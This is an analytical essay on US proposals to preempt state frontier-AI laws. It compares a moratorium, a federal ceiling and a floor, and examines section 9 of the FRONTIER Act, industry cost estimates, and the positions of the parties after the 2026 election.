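A moratorium suspends state laws without replacing them. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from passing or enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Republican leaders later tried to attach a moratorium to the annual defense bill but had to drop it to hold their narrow majority together, PYMNTS reports.

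Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, says the ban would have erased California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act before they took effect. Strictly, the ban would have let both laws stand but stopped the states from enforcing them until the mid-2030s. Developers would have had no federal duties in the meantime.

A ceiling replaces state laws with a federal rule. On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its framework would bar states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States also couldn't penalize developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, but they could still enforce general child-protection laws. A light enough federal standard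 would differ little from a moratorium for frontier developers.

The discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June proposed a temporary ceiling. It would have preempted state regulation "specifically targeting artificial intelligence model development" for three years after enactment, but not laws of general applicability (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the existing state frontier laws. That is hard to reconcile with the preemption clause, because SB 53 applies specifically to companies that train frontier models.

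In July the sponsors narrowed the ceiling to three functions but dropped the time limit. In November Trahan proposed turning it into a floor, which would let more protective state laws stand.

| Design | Federal duties for developers | Effect on state frontier laws | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | None | States can't enforce them | Ten years |
| Time-limited ceiling (June 2026 draft) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, verification | Displaces rules aimed at model development | Three years |
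| Ceiling on three functions (FRONTIER Act, July 2026) | Similar, in three tiers | Displaces rules on disclosure, outside checks and incident reports | No end date |
| Floor (Trahan's revision, November 2026) | Similar, with additions | More protective laws survive | No end date announced |

### The words of section 9

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act is one sentence. According to the U.S. House of Representatives text, no state or local government may "adopt or enforce" any law or other requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in a "Covered Subject Area". There are three such areas:

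- disclosure of catastrophic risks, and of how a developer tests for and reduces them;
- audits, verification and other outside assessments related to those risks, including any approval a state requires before release;
- reports to government about safety and security incidents.

Section 9(c) preserves generally applicable laws, rules for people and companies that use AI, protections for minors, and rules on what state governments buy. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at closely related state statutes and names those of California, New York and Illinois.

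The word "new" makes that aim less certain. It could mean any obligation that a state adds to the federal ones, which would preempt most of SB 53, or only obligations adopted after the Act becomes law, which would leave SB 53 in force. The ban on enforcing as well as adopting state laws supports the broader reading, and so does the sponsors' summary. But the summary is not part of the statute, and California would certainly argue for the narrower reading. Congress could prevent a lawsuit over this by deleting "new" or specifying a cutoff date.

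The clause may also leave room for a much stronger kind of state law. New York's original RAISE Act would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Such a ban requires no disclosure, outside assessment or incident report, so it might fall outside all three areas. If so, a state could ban the release of a dangerous model even though it couldn't require the developer to submit a test report. The developer could still argue that the ban obstructs the federal scheme, especially if a federally licensed verifier had approved the model.

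In another respect the clause is too broad. The bill defines an AI developer as almost anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, and the area on incident reports covers incidents involving any "AI model", not only a frontier model. Suppose a laboratory uses 10^24 operations to train a model that designs viruses. The Act would impose no duties on the laboratory, because the model is far below the compute threshold, but states couldn't require it to report the theft of the model's weights.

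California's rules on driverless cars could raise a similar problem. Companies that test these cars there must report collisions, and many train their own driving models. A company might argue that the reporting requirement is a new obligation on an AI developer. California could reply that the heading of that part of the bill refers to "Frontier AI" and that the bill lets states regulate the use of AI. The state would probably win, but replacing "AI model" with "frontier model" in the bill would avoid the dispute.

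### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a ceiling argue that because developers sell the same model in every state, differing state duties raise their costs, and that those costs slow useful work. They also argue that Congress can write a better rule than fifty legislatures can.

Developers do sell nationally, but the claim that they face different duties in different states is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because the California, New York and Illinois laws largely agree. A developer can write one framework for all three and meet the shortest reporting deadline. It would still have some extra paperwork, registration in New York and Illinois, and a yearly audit in Illinois. The audit is a real expense, but only Illinois requires it, so the expense comes from a strict rule rather than a conflict among states. The FRONTIER Act would also require a yearly audit.

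Contradictory duties are a better reason for federal action than many compatible ones. For example, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said at a December 1 panel that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But the clause in section 9 wouldn't fix this, because it leaves child-safety and privacy laws alone.

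The frontier laws could still diverge. Utah's HB 286, which died in the state senate this year, used the same compute and revenue thresholds as the three existing laws. It would also have required child-protection plans for large chatbots and given whistleblowers a right to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast. Trahan says New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act. If ten states each added a different requirement, a developer would have ten extra duties, even with no conflict among them.

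Neither side offers much evidence on whether such costs slow useful work. Schruers says inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most. That is plausible for laws on hiring software or chatbots, but the heavier frontier duties apply only to large developers. Trahan replies that California's SB 53 has been in force since January and many of the world's top AI companies are still in the state. That is weak evidence too, because a company that moved to Nevada would still be covered by the law.

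Congress has advantages over the states. It can pay for classified testing, license verifiers for the whole country and give an official the power to stop a model. These advantages support a ceiling only if Congress uses them, and they don't support a moratorium.

### CCIA's $600 billion

The most prominent estimate of the cost of state AI laws comes from CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, who calculated in November 2025 that preempting them would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity.

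Federal taxes usually come to about 17 percent of national output, so $561 billion in extra revenue implies roughly $3.3 trillion in extra output, close to 1 percent of what the country is likely to produce over the decade. If state laws slowed adoption by only half as much as Wagener assumes, the extra revenue would also fall by about half.

The $600 billion estimate is also weak evidence about the effects of frontier laws. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, and very few of those concern catastrophic risk. Section 9 would leave most of the 131 in place, including many of the rules on how businesses use AI. If the $600 billion would come mainly from AI adoption, the FRONTIER Act's ceiling could produce only a small part of it. The estimate also excludes any harm that state laws might prevent.

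### The case for letting states act

Supporters of state laws argue first that Congress has not acted, which is beyond dispute. They also argue that states learn from one another and that state attorneys general provide more enforcers, but those claims are open to dispute.

There is some evidence that lawmakers are learning from state laws. New York borrowed California's definitions, Illinois added an audit, and Trahan calls the state laws a blueprint for Congress. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, told the December panel that the states are "laboratories of democracy". The phrase goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932) that one state could try an experiment without risk to the rest of the country.

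So far, though, legislators have copied each other's wording more than they have learned from results. Illinois hasn't held an audit yet, and California hasn't published its first summary of incidents. Brandeis's condition doesn't quite fit either. If a state's weak law lets a developer release a model that helps someone start a pandemic, the disease will spread to other states. Fiefia himself thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states should keep child safety, deepfakes and fraud. He still plans to reintroduce his frontier bill in the coming session, presumably because he doesn't want to wait for Congress.

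More enforcers would help when a federal administration doesn't want to sue. But Congress can add enforcers without keeping state laws. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let state attorneys general sue over violations of the federal rules.

The bill's section on verification limits that power. If the US attorney general is already suing a developer over a violation, a state attorney general can't sue over the same one. If the state sues first and the federal government follows, the state's case stops until the federal case ends, and resumes only if a court dismisses the federal case without a binding resolution on the merits. Suppose California sues a developer for refusing its verifier access, and a US attorney general sympathetic to the developer files a second suit and settles for a token sum. If the settlement counts as a binding resolution, California's case would not resume. Congress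 could let a state continue its case unless a judge found the federal settlement adequate.

### When one state governs the country

Opponents object that one large state can in effect set national policy, even if its laws are good. A developer that must publish a framework for California will publish the same one for everyone, and an Illinois audit will examine a company whose customers live in all fifty states. About 96 percent of the country's people live outside Illinois and could not vote for its legislators.

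The objection is serious, but it doesn't show that a federal rule would be better. Customers in other states also benefit from the audit. If Congress thinks Illinois has gone too far, it can overrule the state, and a voter in Ohio can at least ask her representative to do so. The objection is strongest against a requirement that shapes the model itself, since a developer would probably have to change the product for everyone, but current state laws mostly require publication and reporting.

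A floor would not remove this problem, because the strictest state could still set the standard. The Clean Air Act offers a compromise. States generally can't set their own emission standards for new cars, but California can ask the federal government for a waiver, and other states may then adopt California's rules. Manufacturers face at most two standards. A similar clause for frontier models would let one or two states experiment while limiting how many sets of rules a developer has to follow, but it would also give the administration in power control over the waiver.

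### Hard cases under a ceiling and a floor

Suppose that after the FRONTIER Act passes, Illinois requires compliance audits twice a year instead of once. Section 9 would void the change because auditing is a covered area and the extra audit is a new requirement under any interpretation. If the Act set a floor instead, the change would probably stand, and a developer could use one of the two audits to meet the yearly federal requirement.

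The ceiling could end a state audit requirement for some companies near the thresholds without replacing it. A conglomerate with high sales but little AI spending could count as large under Illinois law and still fall into the lowest federal tier. Congress wouldn't require it to have an audit, and if section 9 displaced the existing Illinois law, Illinois couldn't either. Congress could avoid this gap by preempting state duties only for developers that have an equivalent federal duty.

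**An amended state law.** Suppose New York shortens its deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 48. A federal floor would allow the new deadline, but section 9 would preempt it, and it might be unclear whether the old one still applied. If "new" covers only obligations adopted after the Act, the 72-hour rule would still be enforceable, but the state would have to show that its amendment hadn't replaced it. Legislators might then leave an outdated law unamended for fear of losing it.

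If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, the patient's family could sue the developer for negligence in a California court. Section 9 would allow the suit because negligence law applies to everyone, not just AI developers. If the Act had displaced SB 53, the family couldn't rely on a violation of that statute, but it could still argue that a careful company would have followed its own published framework.

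The developer could argue that the lawsuit conflicts with the federal scheme. In *Geier v. American Honda*, the Supreme Court allowed such a defense even though the auto safety statute expressly preserved common-law liability. Congress would protect the developer more directly if it turned the White House framework's language on other people's unlawful conduct into a ban on civil suits. Trahan's CLAIM Act would instead make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

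Section 9 has no start date of its own, which could leave a gap between state and federal rules. If the Act became law on March 1, 2027, and section 9 took effect that day, section 9 could immediately stop California from enforcing the duty to publish a framework. The federal minimum requirements would be due by August 28, 2027, and developers' federal frameworks and first audits by March 1, 2028. For that year, a large developer could take its framework off its website without breaking either law. The wait for independent verification could be longer, since that duty depends on when the first verifier gets a license.

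A floor would largely avoid this gap, because a state law in force is more protective than a federal rule that doesn't exist yet. With a ceiling, Congress could keep each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect, much as AVERI has asked.

### Who decides what is more protective

A federal floor, unlike a ceiling, requires someone to decide whether the state or federal law protects the public better. California's 15-day reporting deadline is plainly weaker than the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours. But a state law that required reports within 24 hours, and only for incidents that had killed someone, would be harder to compare, because it would be faster than the federal rule but cover far fewer events.

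The answer depends partly on whether one compares whole laws or single provisions. Comparing provisions would keep the 24-hour deadline for deaths and apply the federal rule to everything else. Federal health-privacy rules work roughly this way, letting "more stringent" state provisions stand and listing what counts as more stringent, such as giving patients better access to their own records. A list for frontier models could include shorter deadlines, wider definitions of an incident and more frequent audits.

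Some comparisons would still be hard. If a state made developers publish detailed biological test results, outside scientists could check more, but attackers might also learn which safeguards to target.

Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is less protective than Trahan's floor, but she has released only a section-by-section summary of her bill. If the statute leaves the decision to courts, developers will have to wait for lawsuits, and judges may disagree. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could decide faster and with more technical knowledge, but a hostile administration could then declare every strict state law less protective. One solution is to let a state law stand unless the Under Secretary publishes a decision finding it weaker than the floor, and to let the state challenge that decision in court.

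Judging by the federal text alone, the industry is mostly right to worry that a floor would leave the patchwork in place. Displacing weaker state laws saves developers little, because a company that meets the federal standard will usually meet a weaker state standard too. But all three state laws already let developers meet some duties by following an equivalent federal rule, so much of the duplication could disappear while the states kept control.

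### Where the parties stand after the election

The November election results weakened the case for a ceiling in Congress. Democrats will control both chambers in January, and Trahan's revision would displace only state laws weaker than the federal rules. She previously accepted much broader preemption. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support preemption before he persuaded her, according to LawAI, and the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities helped change her mind. She now calls the July bill's safety and transparency requirements "table stakes".

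Republicans disagree among themselves. The White House still wants a national standard, and in June the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was promoting a package that combined preemption with protections for children and artists. Her spokesperson told Axios that this was not "blanket pre-emption" (*White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws*, 2026). Fiefia signed a letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states opposing the June draft's three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told the panel. His complaint applies even more strongly to section 9, which never expires.

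The industry's position on preemption is fairly flexible. Schruers said that the objective is a harmonized national approach, not preemption "for its own sake." But Schruers's trade group doesn't speak for every frontier laboratory, and a developer that already publishes a framework and hires auditors has less to lose from state rules than a competitor that does neither.

State attorneys general have reason to resist a ceiling, both for the public's sake and for their own offices', because it would take away statutes they enforce. In May 2025, forty attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to reject the ten-year moratorium. They may object less to section 9 because it preserves consumer protection law and the bill lets them sue. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November, which will probably add to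 the opposition.

Safety and consumer groups are divided over how much preemption to accept. Public Knowledge came to support the FRONTIER Act after its sponsors narrowed the preemption in July, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still calls the preemption controversial and objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave any direct conflicts to ordinary preemption law. If Congress did that, the choice between a floor and a ceiling would matter less at first, but states would still need the federal law to be a floor so they could respond to new dangers.

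A floor has the votes to pass the House but would need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. McQue (2026) notes in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* that Trump could also veto it, though Senator Bernie Sanders told her that the president might be persuadable on AI safety because he "changes his mind every day". Neither Fiefia nor Butler expects a comprehensive federal law within a year. The state laws remain in force until Congress passes one, so delay favors the people who want to keep them.
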